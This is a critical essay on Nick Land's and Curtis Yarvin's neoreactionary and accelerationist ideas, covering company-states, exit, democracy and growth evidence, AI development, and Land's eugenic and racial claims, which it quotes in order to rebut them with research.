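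Hoppe's comparison assumes that the king is secure. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged this assumption in his "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" (2013), citing the civil wars, usurpers and disputed successions of real monarchies. A king who may lose his throne next year has the same reason as the president to fell the forest. Modern autocracies are not especially durable either. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) classified the governments of about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 and found that autocracies lasted about 17 years on average and democracies about 23. These figures describe regimes, not individual rulers, but a ruler's claim to own a country depends on the survival of the regime that recognises it.

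Even a secure king may slow technology down. Emperor Francis I of Austria resisted railways because he feared they would bring revolution. New industries create rich and mobile people who may not want an emperor, so a ruler who owns the country can have good long-term reasons to keep it backward. Hoppe didn't need to worry about this because he was concerned with protecting property, but Land does because he wants acceleration.

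### The ratchet and the Cathedral

Land thinks it is hopeless to expect a democracy to vote for thrift, because each expansion of the state creates people who depend on it. Under these conditions, he writes, "a thrifty politician is simply an incompetent politician". For example, a new subsidy might give 100,000 farmers $10,000 each and cost 100 million taxpayers $10 each. Many of the farmers will vote on this issue alone, but hardly any taxpayers will change parties over $10. After a few thousand such programmes the state is enormous, although most voters might have preferred a smaller one.

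On Xenosystems he called the result a "degenerative ratchet", after the tool that turns in only one direction. First Things' *A Primer on Neo-Reaction* describes a further mechanism. Votes and press coverage are supposed to show a government how well it is doing, but a government that learns to shape public opinion can win more of both without governing any better, like a school that teaches to the test. Any democratic attempt at reform then has to pass through the same corrupted feedback, so the decline continues.

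Land's claim that democracies cannot reverse the growth of government spending is false. New Zealand abolished nearly all its farm subsidies in the mid-1980s, and Sweden cut public spending from about two-thirds of national income in 1993 to about half. Both countries acted after a financial crisis, so it may take a crisis to prompt such cuts.

His explanation of why people don't notice is the Cathedral, Yarvin's name for universities, the press and the civil service taken as one system. In this account, nobody directs it. A professor who identifies a new social problem may win a grant, a journalist gets a story from the warning, and an official can ask for a budget to deal with it. All of them may be sincere, but ideas that give the state more to do are the most successful. Yarvin calls the resulting outlook Universalism. He regards its belief in equality and progress as a form of Protestantism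 without God, whose followers still hunt heretics, and he traces it back through American Progressives and Unitarians to the Puritans of seventeenth-century England.

The account of incentives has some merit, since few academics win grants by showing that a problem doesn't exist. The genealogy is a much weaker argument, because a belief can have religious origins and still be true. In the 1930s the sociologist Robert Merton argued that English Puritanism had also helped modern science to grow, and neoreactionaries don't reject science for that reason.

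Land also changes what "the Cathedral" means. Yarvin uses the term for a particular set of institutions with a history, but in "Re-Accelerationism" Land defines it by its function, as whatever it would take to stop capitalism from running away. He had already defined capital in the same way, as whatever speeds up social change. Under these definitions, nobody could show that a university, as part of the Cathedral, had accelerated technology, because Land could count it as capital to the extent that it did.

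The blogger who reprinted the post prefers Land's early work and thinks he later blamed the wrong side of politics for holding back technology. Populists who want to expel immigrants, bring back old factories and restore traditional roles for women are also trying to return society to a familiar state, which is what negative feedback does. By this test, much of the political right is part of the decelerator. Land partly concedes the point when he mocks the neoreactionaries who blame the Cathedral for failing to stop modernity.

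Elections allow voters to stop a technology, but they don't determine whether voters will. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors. France, equally democratic, was then getting about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power.

### The state as a company

Yarvin's remedy goes back to "A Formalist Manifesto", which he published in April 2007. According to emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), he treats violence as an engineering problem instead of a moral one, and dismisses both pacifism and social justice as solutions. He argues that people fight when it is unclear who controls what. His proposal, formalism, is to find out who really holds power and give them legal title to it.

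Applied to a whole country, this becomes neocameralism, named after the administrative doctrine of eighteenth-century Prussia. In Yarvin's words, "a state is a business which owns a country". Its shareholders have one vote per share and elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. The residents are customers and have no vote. Yarvin's historical model is Frederick the Great, but Hui (2017), in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, points out that Frederick rejected the divine right of kings, while Yarvin calls himself a Jacobite and defends it.

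Land explains how a democracy might be converted into a state owned by shareholders. Someone would first work out who holds power now, by finding out whom businesses pay for political favours and how much those favours are worth. Officials, judges, journalists and academics would then receive shares in proportion to their influence, so the new state would in effect buy out the Cathedral. Voters might get some shares too, since politicians spend money to win them, though Land would estimate their portion "with appropriate derision".

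This is a clever answer to Hoppe's problem. A share's price reflects the profits that investors expect for decades ahead, so a manager who felled the forest too early would see the price drop at once and might lose his job. The design also improves on monarchy, because a board can replace a bad manager, while a kingdom has to take whichever heir is born. Xenogothic's *Centrism and the Business Ontology of Patchwork* (2018) quotes Yarvin's comparison of a royal family to a family business and of his own state to a public corporation. The post is favorable to the idea of small states but argues that they need not be modeled on companies, which are as open to capture as anything else.

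If the manager of an ordinary company refuses to leave, the shareholders can go to court and the police will remove him. A sovereign company has no court above it, and its manager commands the police. Yarvin discussed this difficulty in the comments on Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009). A reader had objected that generals would fight each other for the state's revenue, as they had under many kings. The reader added that the present American system is at least a good Schelling point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. Soldiers obey whoever won the election because they expect other soldiers to. Yarvin replied that "you need a cryptographic command chain". He said that "technology obviates loyalty" because the weapons would ultimately respond only to the shareholders.

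Some neoreactionaries doubt this. In *Checked Power* (2016), Anomaly UK writes that shareholder control of a sovereign company absolutely requires the weapon locks, but doubts that they are practical. This scepticism seems right, because somebody has to make, install and repair the locks, and an officer who controls the repair shop may end up controlling the army. Even with the missiles locked, a general can also threaten shareholders or their families at home with a weapon as simple as a knife.

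Without the locks, little separates neocameralism from ordinary dictatorship. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander credits Yarvin with admitting that twentieth-century dictatorships were horrifying and with looking for new designs, but complains that he later gave up that search and embraced the sort of populist strongman he used to warn against.

### Exit without voice

In *Patchwork* (2008), Yarvin proposed replacing today's countries with tens of thousands of small company-states that would compete for residents, who could leave but not vote. Unqualified Reservations, the site that carries his old blog, promises readers of the plan "clean streets, negligible crime, invincible robot armies, and world peace".

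The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers of a failing company can take their business elsewhere, which is exit, or complain, which is voice. Voting is a form of voice. Land summarizes Yarvin's design as "No voice, free exit" and describes disappointed libertarians as already moving toward it. In an online discussion in April 2009, the investor Peter Thiel had written, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He hoped that capitalism could escape politics in cyberspace, in outer space and on the oceans. Patri Friedman, who wanted to build floating cities, called free exit "the only Universal Human Right".

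Yarvin wants exit to produce better government, while Land cares more about the competition between states than about any particular state. In "Re-Accelerationism" he describes the objective as an escape into runaway growth, "strictly equivalent to intelligence explosion", and says it is by no means obvious that monarchs have a part to play. A single company-state could ban machine intelligence as easily as a parliament could. But if there were ten thousand states, engineers and investors would leave any state that banned it for one that hadn't, and the states with bans would become poorer and weaker than the rest. No one would have to want this outcome, and the company-states wouldn't have to govern well, as long as there were many of them and no authority above them. This is Land's argument about competing minds, applied to governments.

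Hirschman himself did not think exit could simply replace voice. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad although their customers could switch to lorries. The first customers to leave were those who cared most about good service and would have complained most effectively. Public money covered the losses. A company-state could decline in a similar way if its most capable residents left and its managers lived off the others.

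The others would have good reason to worry. Suppose that leaving would cost a family $60,000 in moving expenses, lost wages and the hurried sale of a house, and that they would otherwise stay for 20 years. Their state could treat them up to $3,000 a year worse than its neighbours would before they gained by leaving. A programmer with savings and a job offer abroad might leave over $300 a year. A manager who wants to maximise profit should therefore treat the programmer well and take more from the family, and take the most from people who own a farm or look after an elderly parent.

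The right of exit also does not oblige any other state to admit those who leave, and a state run for profit has a reason to refuse people who are old, sick or unskilled. Yarvin raised this problem himself in *Patchwork*. After joking about turning unprofitable residents into fuel for buses, he suggested keeping them permanently in sealed cells with a virtual world to live in. The United Nations estimated that international migrants made up less than 4 per cent of the world's population in 2024. Many people stay in their home country because they like it there, but governments evidently do not compete for residents the way supermarkets compete for customers.

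Somebody must also enforce free exit. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after more than two million of its people had left, many of them young and skilled. A company-state that was losing its best engineers would have a similar motive to stop them from leaving. Any authority that could force it to let them go would be a higher government, which the patchwork is supposed to do without.

Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard who debated Yarvin there in May 2025, rejects the idea of residents as customers. She has long argued that American institutions need rebuilding, so she can accept much of what Yarvin says about their failures. She defends democracy on the grounds that people with no share in power are open to domination, however well their rulers treat them. Yarvin writes that political freedom is "unimportant by definition when government is stable and effective". In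 Allen's view, people need that freedom because they cannot count on a government to stay stable and effective, and they may be unable to leave once it changes.

### Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai and China

Yarvin names Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the nearest modern equivalents of his company-states. They have little crime, prosperous economies and, as he sees it, no meaningful democracy. Land, who was living in Shanghai, included a table of regimes in his essay. It lists typical annual growth of 5 to 10 per cent for "authoritarian capitalism" and 0 to 3 per cent for social democracy.

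The table compares countries at different stages of development. A poor country can copy machines that richer countries had to invent, so it can grow quickly under several kinds of government. Japan grew by more than 9 per cent a year for much of the 1950s and 1960s under elected governments. Hong Kong and Singapore slowed down as they became rich.

The three cities also fit the model poorly. Singapore holds regular elections, although the same party has won all of them since 1959, and its government owns most of the land and built the flats most citizens live in. Hong Kong's colonial governors answered to an elected parliament in London. In 2020 Beijing, a sovereign the city's residents hadn't chosen, imposed a security law they could do little about. In Dubai about nine residents in ten are foreigners, and most of them need a job or an investment to stay. All three cities earn much of their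 income from trade with bigger neighbours, which not every country can do.

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, objects that Land observes these places from a distance and projects onto them "a common will to sacrifice politics for productivity". He calls this sinofuturism, the belief that China took in Western technology without resistance while political correctness slowed the West down. The economist Milton Friedman, Patri's grandfather, had already praised Hong Kong for escaping the "vagaries of politics". In Hui's account, China's rush to modernise had a political cause, its defeat in the Opium Wars. Hui (2025), in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, adds that the hurry has dissolved traditions and family structures and left many people in East Asia unhappy. He also reports that "The Dark Enlightenment" has become popular among young readers in China.

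Hui's objection works against the view that Singaporeans or Chinese people chose to trade politics for growth. It is weaker against the claim that they got the growth, since a government can deliver growth even if its people never chose that trade. To judge that claim, we need figures for many countries, including the dictatorships that neoreactionaries seldom mention.

### Growth with and without elections

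*Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), is the most influential study. It uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counts a country as democratic only when several sources agree, which yields 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. The main difficulty was timing. "Dictatorships collapse when they're having economic problems," Acemoglu told MIT News, so a new democracy usually inherits a slump, which can look like an effect of democracy in a careless comparison.

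"Democracy Does Cause Growth" uses three methods to separate democracy's effect on income from other influences. The first compares countries while adjusting for each one's income in the preceding years. The second weights countries according to how likely each was estimated to be to become democratic. The third uses waves of democratisation among neighbouring countries, which can push a country towards democracy for reasons outside its own economy. All three methods showed that becoming democratic raised income per person by roughly 20 to 25 per cent over 25 years. A 20 per cent gain over that period is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

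Acemoglu and colleagues are less sure how democracy raises growth, but they found signs that democracies invest more in capital, schooling and health, the reverse of what Hoppe's theory predicts. They also tested an idea that Land relies on when he calls democracy a "lagging indicator", something countries acquire after industry has made them rich. Income did not predict which countries became democratic, though it had some effect on which democracies collapsed. *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2026) describes a similar finding by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues in 2000, that wealth sustains democracies but does not create them. Land is therefore right that rich countries would tend to be democracies even if democracy did nothing for growth. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid mistaking this pattern for an effect of democracy by following the same countries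 over time.

Later work has made the benefit look smaller and less certain. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) gives long-run effects from 16 to 26 per cent, depending on the statistical method. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same data but let the effect vary by country, and found an average of about 10 per cent. He also showed that dropping between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations makes the result from regional waves statistically insignificant. The re-analysis in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) gives estimates close to the original ones, but they lose statistical significance when the sample includes only countries whose status changed.

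Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, offers a reason for this fragility. He paired each country's economic record with the political history of another country chosen at random, added an effect of known size, and checked whether the standard method found it. He repeated this ten thousand times for each size and concluded that the method reliably detects an effect only if democracy makes countries about 16 per cent richer. Across many reasonable versions of the analysis, the average estimate was about 9 per cent. There may not be enough countries to measure an effect of that size. Part of any gain may come from abroad, since Park, in *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?*, argues that earlier studies ignored a "democratic favor channel" in international relations.

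*The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) gives Land much more support. Narita and Sudo found that democracy slowed growth between 2001 and 2019. They relied on historical factors that influence how democratic a country is today, such as how many European settlers died in a colony. Where settlers died quickly, the colonial power tended to set up a harsh regime that gave people few rights, and its effects often lasted. Using each of five such factors separately, they estimated that an increase in democracy equal to the gap between Mexico and Denmark lowered growth by about 2 percentage points a year. The gap between China and the United States is three times as large by their measure, which would account for most of the difference between the two countries' growth rates in those years.

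That is hard to believe, because China was also much poorer and had more to copy. The historical facts may partly reflect the same difference in wealth, since colonies where settlers survived tended to become rich, and poor countries were catching up in this period. Narita and Sudo report that adjusting for initial income changes little, but they grant that none of their five methods is ideal. Even if they are right, their result doesn't fit Land's theory very well. A brake on technology should reduce research spending, new businesses and productivity, but they find that these explain little of the slower growth, which they trace to lower investment and trade.

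Campos and colleagues separated full autocracies from hybrid regimes, which combine some democratic institutions with weak accountability, and found that hybrids are about 20 per cent poorer than either democracies or autocracies. In their preferred estimate, permanently leaving hybrid rule eventually raises a country's income by 24 per cent if it becomes a democracy and by 18 per cent if it becomes an autocracy. (Their discussion accidentally swaps these two figures, and in some of their other estimates autocracy comes out slightly ahead.) A neoreactionary could find some support in this, because stable autocracies do about as well as democracies.

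A democracy that set out to become a company-state would probably have to pass through a hybrid regime, the worst-performing kind of government, with no assurance of becoming an autocracy. None of the 433 regime changes in the data went directly from democracy to autocracy. Countries that gave up democracy became hybrids first, and hybrid regimes last about 15 years on average. Three countries in the data, Singapore, Laos and Syria, moved away from democracy and never towards it.

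### AI companies in a democracy

Most of this evidence concerns countries that were catching up, but Land's claim is about the most advanced technology. The growth of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States is an obvious difficulty for that claim. Their most important suppliers are in democracies too. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Even the Cathedral contributed, as Geoffrey Hinton and other academics used public grants to keep neural network research going when few companies were interested.

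Neoreactionaries answer that all this happened in spite of democracy. A post at Econlib (2008) quotes Yarvin's view that technical progress "camouflaged and ameliorated" the failures of twentieth-century government. The post then poses a choice between today's technology with nineteenth-century government and today's government with nineteenth-century technology. Most people would keep today's technology. This shows that technology has improved life more than government has, but not that the technology would have appeared without the government, which paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet.

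Yarvin also argues that companies are small monarchies, and that Apple makes good laptops because a chief executive runs it. But Apple's chief executive can't imprison customers and has to obey courts he doesn't control. Many companies also fail. Investors can accept this because they own shares in several, but most people can't spread the risk of a failed government in the same way because they live in only one country.

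Land would have a better reply on the Asian suppliers. TSMC opened in 1987, a few months before Taiwan ended nearly four decades of martial law, and Samsung entered the memory business while a general ruled South Korea. Authoritarian governments helped start these industries, but the industries have since flourished under elected governments for more than thirty years, with little sign that democracy has slowed them.

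Land can still say that everything would have gone faster without elections. The best available comparison is China, which has no competitive elections, a huge supply of engineers and a government that wants to lead in AI. Hui describes the shock in the West when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in early 2025. Chinese companies have come close to the American leaders without overtaking them, but they started later and American export controls have denied them the best chips, which complicates the comparison. If democracy slows AI at all, America's other advantages have so far outweighed the effect. Land could attribute this to the strength of the forces driving the technology, but if those forces can prevail under democracy, he has less reason to want democracy removed.

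## Ranking people by intelligence

Land objects to democracy's spending, but also to its giving every adult the same vote and the same rights. He measures the worth of people and machines by their intelligence, and he thinks people are unequal in it. He also thinks intelligence comes only from selection, in which some competitors survive and others disappear, so he believes a society that protects the losers destroys value. A former doctoral student recalls in Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* that Land loathed the language of human rights and wanted to debunk the idea behind it, that we all belong to one humanity.

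### "Hell-Baked" and "The Monkey Trap"

In "Hell-Baked", a Xenosystems post, Land accepts the label "social Darwinist", which most people use as an insult. He defines social Darwinism as "the proposition that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us", meaning that natural selection did not stop applying to people when they invented farming and hospitals. Health, beauty and intelligence exist, he argues, because animals with less of them tended to die early or have no offspring over millions of years. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell" and that people degenerate "to the precise extent that we are spared".

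"The Monkey Trap" applies this to human history. A dolphin would have to be much cleverer than we are to build a furnace, because it has no hands. Apes with thumbs could start as soon as they were barely clever enough, so the first technological species on Earth is probably about as stupid as such a species can be. (Bostrom says much the same in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.)

Land then borrows from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that in England before about 1800 the richest men left roughly twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few good positions for all these children, so many moved down the social scale and replaced poorer families that had died out. Land infers that a population becomes more intelligent only while people of any ability can expect their descendants to do worse. People dislike this prospect, so they "make history instead",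 improving their position through politics, and selection weakens. But Clark worked from wills and could not tell whether rich parents had passed on useful genes or useful habits.

### Whether only selection can preserve value

Some biology supports Land's argument. Fish that live in dark caves for thousands of generations lose their eyes, because a blind fish does as well there as a sighted one. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, a few of which may be slightly harmful. In 2016 the geneticist Michael Lynch warned that modern medicine lets slightly harmful mutations build up, and that the damage might be measurable within a few generations in rich countries. But Lynch expected people to respond by investing in more medicine.

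Something can be made by one process and preserved by another. A violin maker may discard fifty instruments before making a good one, but preserving the good one takes a case and occasional repairs. If doctors could correct harmful mutations in embryos, nobody would have to die to keep those mutations rare. Land could answer that populations with better doctors would still outcompete the others. They might, but populations can compete in that way and still treat people with a lot of mercy.

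Selection also doesn't favour intelligence in particular, as the success of ants and bacteria shows. Land's own *The Dark Enlightenment* includes a long quotation from the biologist John H. Campbell, who observes that higher animals are "not the least bit fitter" than microbes, since every living species has the same record of survival. If survival were the measure of worth, a bacterium would be worth as much as a philosopher. Land needs some other reason to rank the philosopher higher, and even then it is an open question whether cruelty or kindness will produce more philosophers. Negarestani accuses this style of thinking of "laundering its commitments into destiny". "Hell-Baked" does this by presenting a preference for intelligence over mercy as a law of nature.

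The claim that equality destroys value also confuses equal ability with equal rights. In *Genetic Diversity and Human Equality*, the geneticist Dobzhansky (1973) accepted that people differ genetically in their abilities, but argued that equal rights are an ethical commitment that doesn't depend on people being the same. He also thought equal opportunity made better use of talent than any caste system, because gifted children are born in every class.

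Later evidence supports him on opportunity. In a 2019 study of American inventors, the economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of the gap. Even someone who cared only about intelligence and what it produces would therefore have a reason to want more equal opportunity.

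### IQ shredders

Land noticed a problem with the cities he admired most. The neoreactionary blogger Spandrell had called Singapore an "IQ shredder", and Land developed the idea in a post that Isegoria's *IQ Shredders* (2014) reprints at length. An IQ shredder is a safe, rich, well-run city that chooses immigrants for their talent and is very good at keeping every adult at work. Bright people move there from across the region, compete for jobs in finance and marketing, and have very few children. Pollack (2015), in *The Problem With Singapore*, compares the city to a black hole that sucks in clever, hard-working people and removes their genes from the future population.

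Spandrell put Singapore's fertility at 0.78 children per woman. The official figure was then about 1.2, though it has since fallen below 1. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself.

Land argues that places like Singapore and Hong Kong use up the talent they depend on. This is awkward for neoreactionaries, because those cities are their best examples of good government. He suggests that the "most hard-core capitalist response" is to turn the human species into self-improving robotic capital before the talent runs out. He adds that he doesn't expect reactionaries to like the idea.

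One reader of the Isegoria post objected that most very bright people have moderately bright parents, who would go on producing them. Another, Gwern, correctly replied that if the brightest tenth have fewer children, selection still works against their genes. The speed of the decline depends on how many people move to rich cities. Suppose 1 per cent of each generation moves, with an average IQ of 130, and has half as many children as everyone else. Weighted by number of children, the parents of the next generation then average 99.85 instead of 100. If their children inherit half the difference, the population loses less than 0.08 points per generation, or one point in about 400 years. If the entire top 10 per cent moved, the loss would be about 0.7 points per generation.

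Measurements also suggest that the change is slow. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that genetic variants associated with longer education were becoming rarer. The average genetic score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, and the researchers thought the full genetic effect might be two or three times as large. Even at three times the measured rate, the average would take more than three centuries to fall by one standard deviation. Gwern was not too worried either, because he expected parents to be able to select embryos within a generation or two.

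Low birth rates can also occur without an "IQ shredder". South Korea depends far less on immigrants than Singapore does, and its fertility has been even lower. A country where everyone has few children will shrink, but its average intelligence won't fall unless its more intelligent people have fewer children than the rest.

### Race and "human biodiversity"

Long passages of "The Dark Enlightenment" are about race. Land draws on "human biodiversity", or HBD, bloggers' name for the claim that races and other populations differ on average in intelligence and temperament, partly for genetic reasons. HBD writers often claim that these differences explain much of the inequality between racial groups. Land says the Cathedral suppresses such ideas and allows only cultural explanations. He writes that stereotypes "generally have high statistical truth-value", and suggests that poor white Southerners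 may have low IQs because of "generations of dysgenic pressure", meaning breeding patterns that lower inherited ability.

He takes one theory from a blogger called hbdchick. The medieval Church forbade marriage between cousins, and hbdchick argues that 1,600 years of marrying outside the family bred north-western Europeans to cooperate with strangers, which helped them build companies and honest governments. A 2019 study by Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues supports part of this. It found that populations with a longer history under the Western Church had weaker kinship ties and were more individualistic. But the researchers attributed these differences to changes in families and culture, which can happen without genetic change.

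Arguments for genetic differences in intelligence between races often begin with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. Studies of twins in rich countries usually find that the heritability of adult IQ is half or more. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen estimated it at 80 per cent, a figure cited in the foreword to Dobzhansky's book. Jensen thought such a high figure made it plausible that genes also explained much of the roughly 15-point gap between the average scores of white and black Americans.

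The figure doesn't support that conclusion. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why with an example about seeds. Suppose a farmer sows one handful from a sack of mixed seed in rich soil and another in poor soil. Within each plot the plants share the same conditions, so any differences in height are genetic and heritability is 100 per cent. The difference between the two plots is still entirely due to the soil. The same thing happens with people. Height is about 80 per cent heritable, but South Koreans are several centimetres taller than North Koreans, who have the same ancestry.

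IQ scores have also risen much faster than genes can change. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 points per decade over roughly a century. At that rate a population gains 15 points in about 54 years. This shows that environments can produce a difference as large as the one Jensen wanted to explain, though it doesn't establish what causes any particular gap between groups.

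Intelligence test scores have recently fallen in some rich countries, but the decline in Norway had an environmental cause and does not support Land's fear of degeneration. In 2018, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of Norwegian conscripts, which had risen for years and then fallen. They found the same rise and fall between older and younger brothers in the same families. Less intelligent families having more children could not produce that pattern.

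DNA studies have not shown that one race is genetically more intelligent than another. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues used data from 1.1 million people of European descent to build a genetic score for education. It explained 11 to 13 per cent of the differences in schooling within that population, but only 1.6 per cent among African Americans. A score that works this badly outside the population it came from cannot be used to rank populations. Heritability estimates and genetic scores do show that genes contribute to differences between individuals, as HBD writers rightly insist, but not that genes cause differences in intelligence between races.

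### The bionic horizon and "hyper-racism"

Land ends "The Dark Enlightenment" by calling all this a digression. He expects technology to make the dispute over genes and culture obsolete, because once people understand their biology they can change it. He uses "bionic horizon" for the point where a population "becomes indistinguishable from its technology". His model is the Oankali, aliens in Octavia Butler's novels who trade genes and constantly redesign themselves.

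Land draws on Campbell's biology. Campbell thinks new species usually come from tiny groups at the edge of an existing species, while large populations hardly change. He therefore proposes that small elites write new genes for themselves and leave the rest of humanity behind. According to a summary that Land quotes, within ten generations these elites would be as far beyond us as we are beyond apes. Land enjoys pointing out, with the line "Think face tentacles," that this offers little comfort to white nationalists, who want grandchildren who look like them.

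In a later post, "Hyper-Racism", Land describes a less exotic route. Successful people meet at the same universities and firms and marry each other, a pattern called assortative mating. As Robert Topinka (2019) quotes him, he expects this to produce a "genetically self-filtering elite" on a path "toward neo-speciation", the splitting of humanity into separate species. The elite could include people of several existing races, but the proposal is still racist in an important sense, since Land ranks populations by heredity and calls one of them "explicitly superior". In *Speculative Whiteness* (2024), Jordan S. Carroll connects these ideas with white supremacist politics and with Land's deep interest in science fiction, discussing blog posts in which Land treats space colonisation as a way of selecting people for their genes, and nerds as a separate species.

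Marriage alone would take an extremely long time to produce a new species. Genetic evidence suggests that many groups in India have married almost entirely among themselves for well over a thousand years, and they are still the same species as their neighbours. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans lived mostly apart for around half a million years, but had children together when they met again. Western elites are much less closed than either. Gene editing might work faster, but then the technology would create the new species, and marriages between people who met at university would hardly matter.

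Land also gives a reason to distrust closed elites. "The Dark Enlightenment" argues that inbreeding makes groups clannish and bad at modern life, and that "racial Übermenschen make no real sense" for this reason. Similarly, Wark describes his early work as treating nationalism as a kind of generalised incest. People who marry someone equally clever need not marry a relative, but in a group small enough to split off as a new species, they would soon run out of unrelated partners.

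### The same scale applied to machines

Anyone who ranks people by intelligence must also rank them against machines. If a superintelligence exceeded the best physicist by as much as the physicist exceeds a chimpanzee, the differences between people would look very small. Land accepts this, writing that from the bionic horizon, whatever comes out of the "dialectics of racial terror" is "trapped in trivialities". Lê thinks this separates Land, who values capitalism because he expects it to make people obsolete, from white nationalists, conservatives and libertarians, who value it for what it does for people, or at least for the West.

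It is then hard to see why he spends so much time on the trivialities. Perhaps he thinks a society with more clever people will build superintelligence sooner. But that would make clever people valuable only until machines can do the work without them. It would also give no reason to rank races, because a company that needs engineers can test each applicant.

Ranking people by intelligence is a problem especially for readers who expect to rank near the top. Suppose a gifted programmer believes that his intelligence entitles him to rule or replace less intelligent people. A superintelligence would have the same claim against him. He might reply that he still matters because he can suffer and has plans and people he loves, but the same is true of the people he wanted to rule. He might also say that everyone above some minimum level of reason counts equally, but nearly all human beings would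 be above it. If he prefers his own race to the machines, he is no longer ranking by intelligence.

Land avoids the contradiction by accepting the loss of the elite along with everyone else. The Awl compares him to Nietzsche and finds a desire to be destroyed in both men, with capitalism as Land's means of destruction. Most people flattered by their rank among humans would presumably not want to go that far.

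### Whether this is fascism

Land denies that he is a fascist, on the grounds that fascism is "a mass anti-capitalist movement". He distrusts the masses and wants corporations to run society. On his blog Xenosystems, he called fascism a "late-stage leftist aberration", and he regards the alt-right, the online white nationalist movement of the 2010s, as populist and "in significant ways anti-capitalist".

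This defines fascism by its followers and its economics. The part about the masses fits the history well, since Mussolini and Hitler led huge parties and depended on rallies, neither of which Land wants. The part about capitalism fits badly, because although both men attacked high finance on their way to power, they destroyed the independent trade unions once they had it. In the 1930s the Nazi government also sold state holdings in banks, shipping and steel to private owners.

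Noys has described the Dark Enlightenment as "an acceleration of capitalism to a fascist point". He treats fascism as something capitalism can turn into. This idea has a long history among Marxists, who have often seen fascism as a way to protect capitalism by getting rid of democracy. By that definition, Land's wish to put corporations in charge is evidence that his politics are fascist, but the definition also covers many military dictatorships that most historians would not call fascist.

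In "On Neoreaction" (2020), the sociologist Roger Burrows judges neoreaction by the content of its ideas, calling it "hyper-neoliberal, technologically deterministic, anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian, pro-eugenicist, racist and, likely, fascist". Most of that list is accurate for Land. But many liberals and socialists also supported eugenics in the early twentieth century, so some of these ideas can occur without fascism, and Burrows himself calls the school only "likely" fascist. "Libertarianism with a fascist streak", the phrase in e-flux's *The right-wing politics of the coming century*, is about as strong a description as the list can support.

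Many historians use Roger Griffin's definition of fascism as a revolutionary nationalism that promises the rebirth of the nation. Land sounds like this in one passage of "The Dark Enlightenment", where he discusses a possible "Western Renaissance", writes that "To be reborn it is first necessary to die" and hopes for a hard collapse. But he thinks China is much more likely to lead the modern world. He wants modernity to be reborn and doesn't seem to mind much where, so he is not a fascist by Griffin's definition, though this does not excuse the eugenics or the claims about race.

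In a 1993 essay, "Making It with Death", Land attacked Nazism as "morality itself", the heir of the witch-burnings and pogroms, and wrote that making a moral case against it would be a disaster. This left him without a moral argument against the Nazis. Xenogothic's *Make the Dark Enlightenment Great Again* (2020) reprints the passage and admits that it has not aged well now that neo-Nazism is growing again. Nearly twenty years after the essay, in "The Dark Enlightenment", Land argued that people who sacrifice modernity to racial purity will be "out-modernized" and defeated. That gives him no objection to a racist state that modernises faster than its rivals and wins.

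## Why campaign for something inevitable

Land expects whoever modernises fastest to win, whatever anyone thinks of the winner, so it is unclear why he argues for this outcome. In the 1890s the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler made the same objection to Marxists, remarking that nobody founds a political party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Arguing for technocapital to escape human control is equally pointless if it will escape anyway. But if argument can affect the outcome, opponents can also argue against it and perhaps stop it.

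Land sometimes avoids the problem by declining to recommend anything. When Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, says that whether he is "for" accelerationism is not really the point, Land answers, "Totally." But earlier in the interview, he discusses communists who want to hasten the market because they expect it to make human labour obsolete. If their recommendations are accelerationist, he says, "then I'm your brother". So he does take a side, and he needs to explain what taking a side can achieve.

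### Speed and direction

Politics might change how fast the process goes but not where it ends. This fits Land's remark about the flat tire, since a flat tire slows a car without turning it round. Land also quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx said he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution".

The position is consistent, but it gives most people a reason to oppose Land. Suppose superintelligence will end humanity in 2040 if nobody interferes, and in 2080 if governments do all they can to slow it down. Those 40 years would hardly matter to a machine civilisation that lasts a billion years, but they would let a child born in 2026 live to 54 instead of dying at 14. Delay might also change the outcome by giving engineers more time to learn how to control such machines. If each generation renewed the delay, it would have the same effect as a ban.

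Land replied in 2017 that the time available for decisions is running out, although people assume they will always have about as long to think as they had before. As a result, he argues, "events increasingly just happen". He imagines accelerationism responding "You're finally saying that now?" to anyone who now wants to do something about it.

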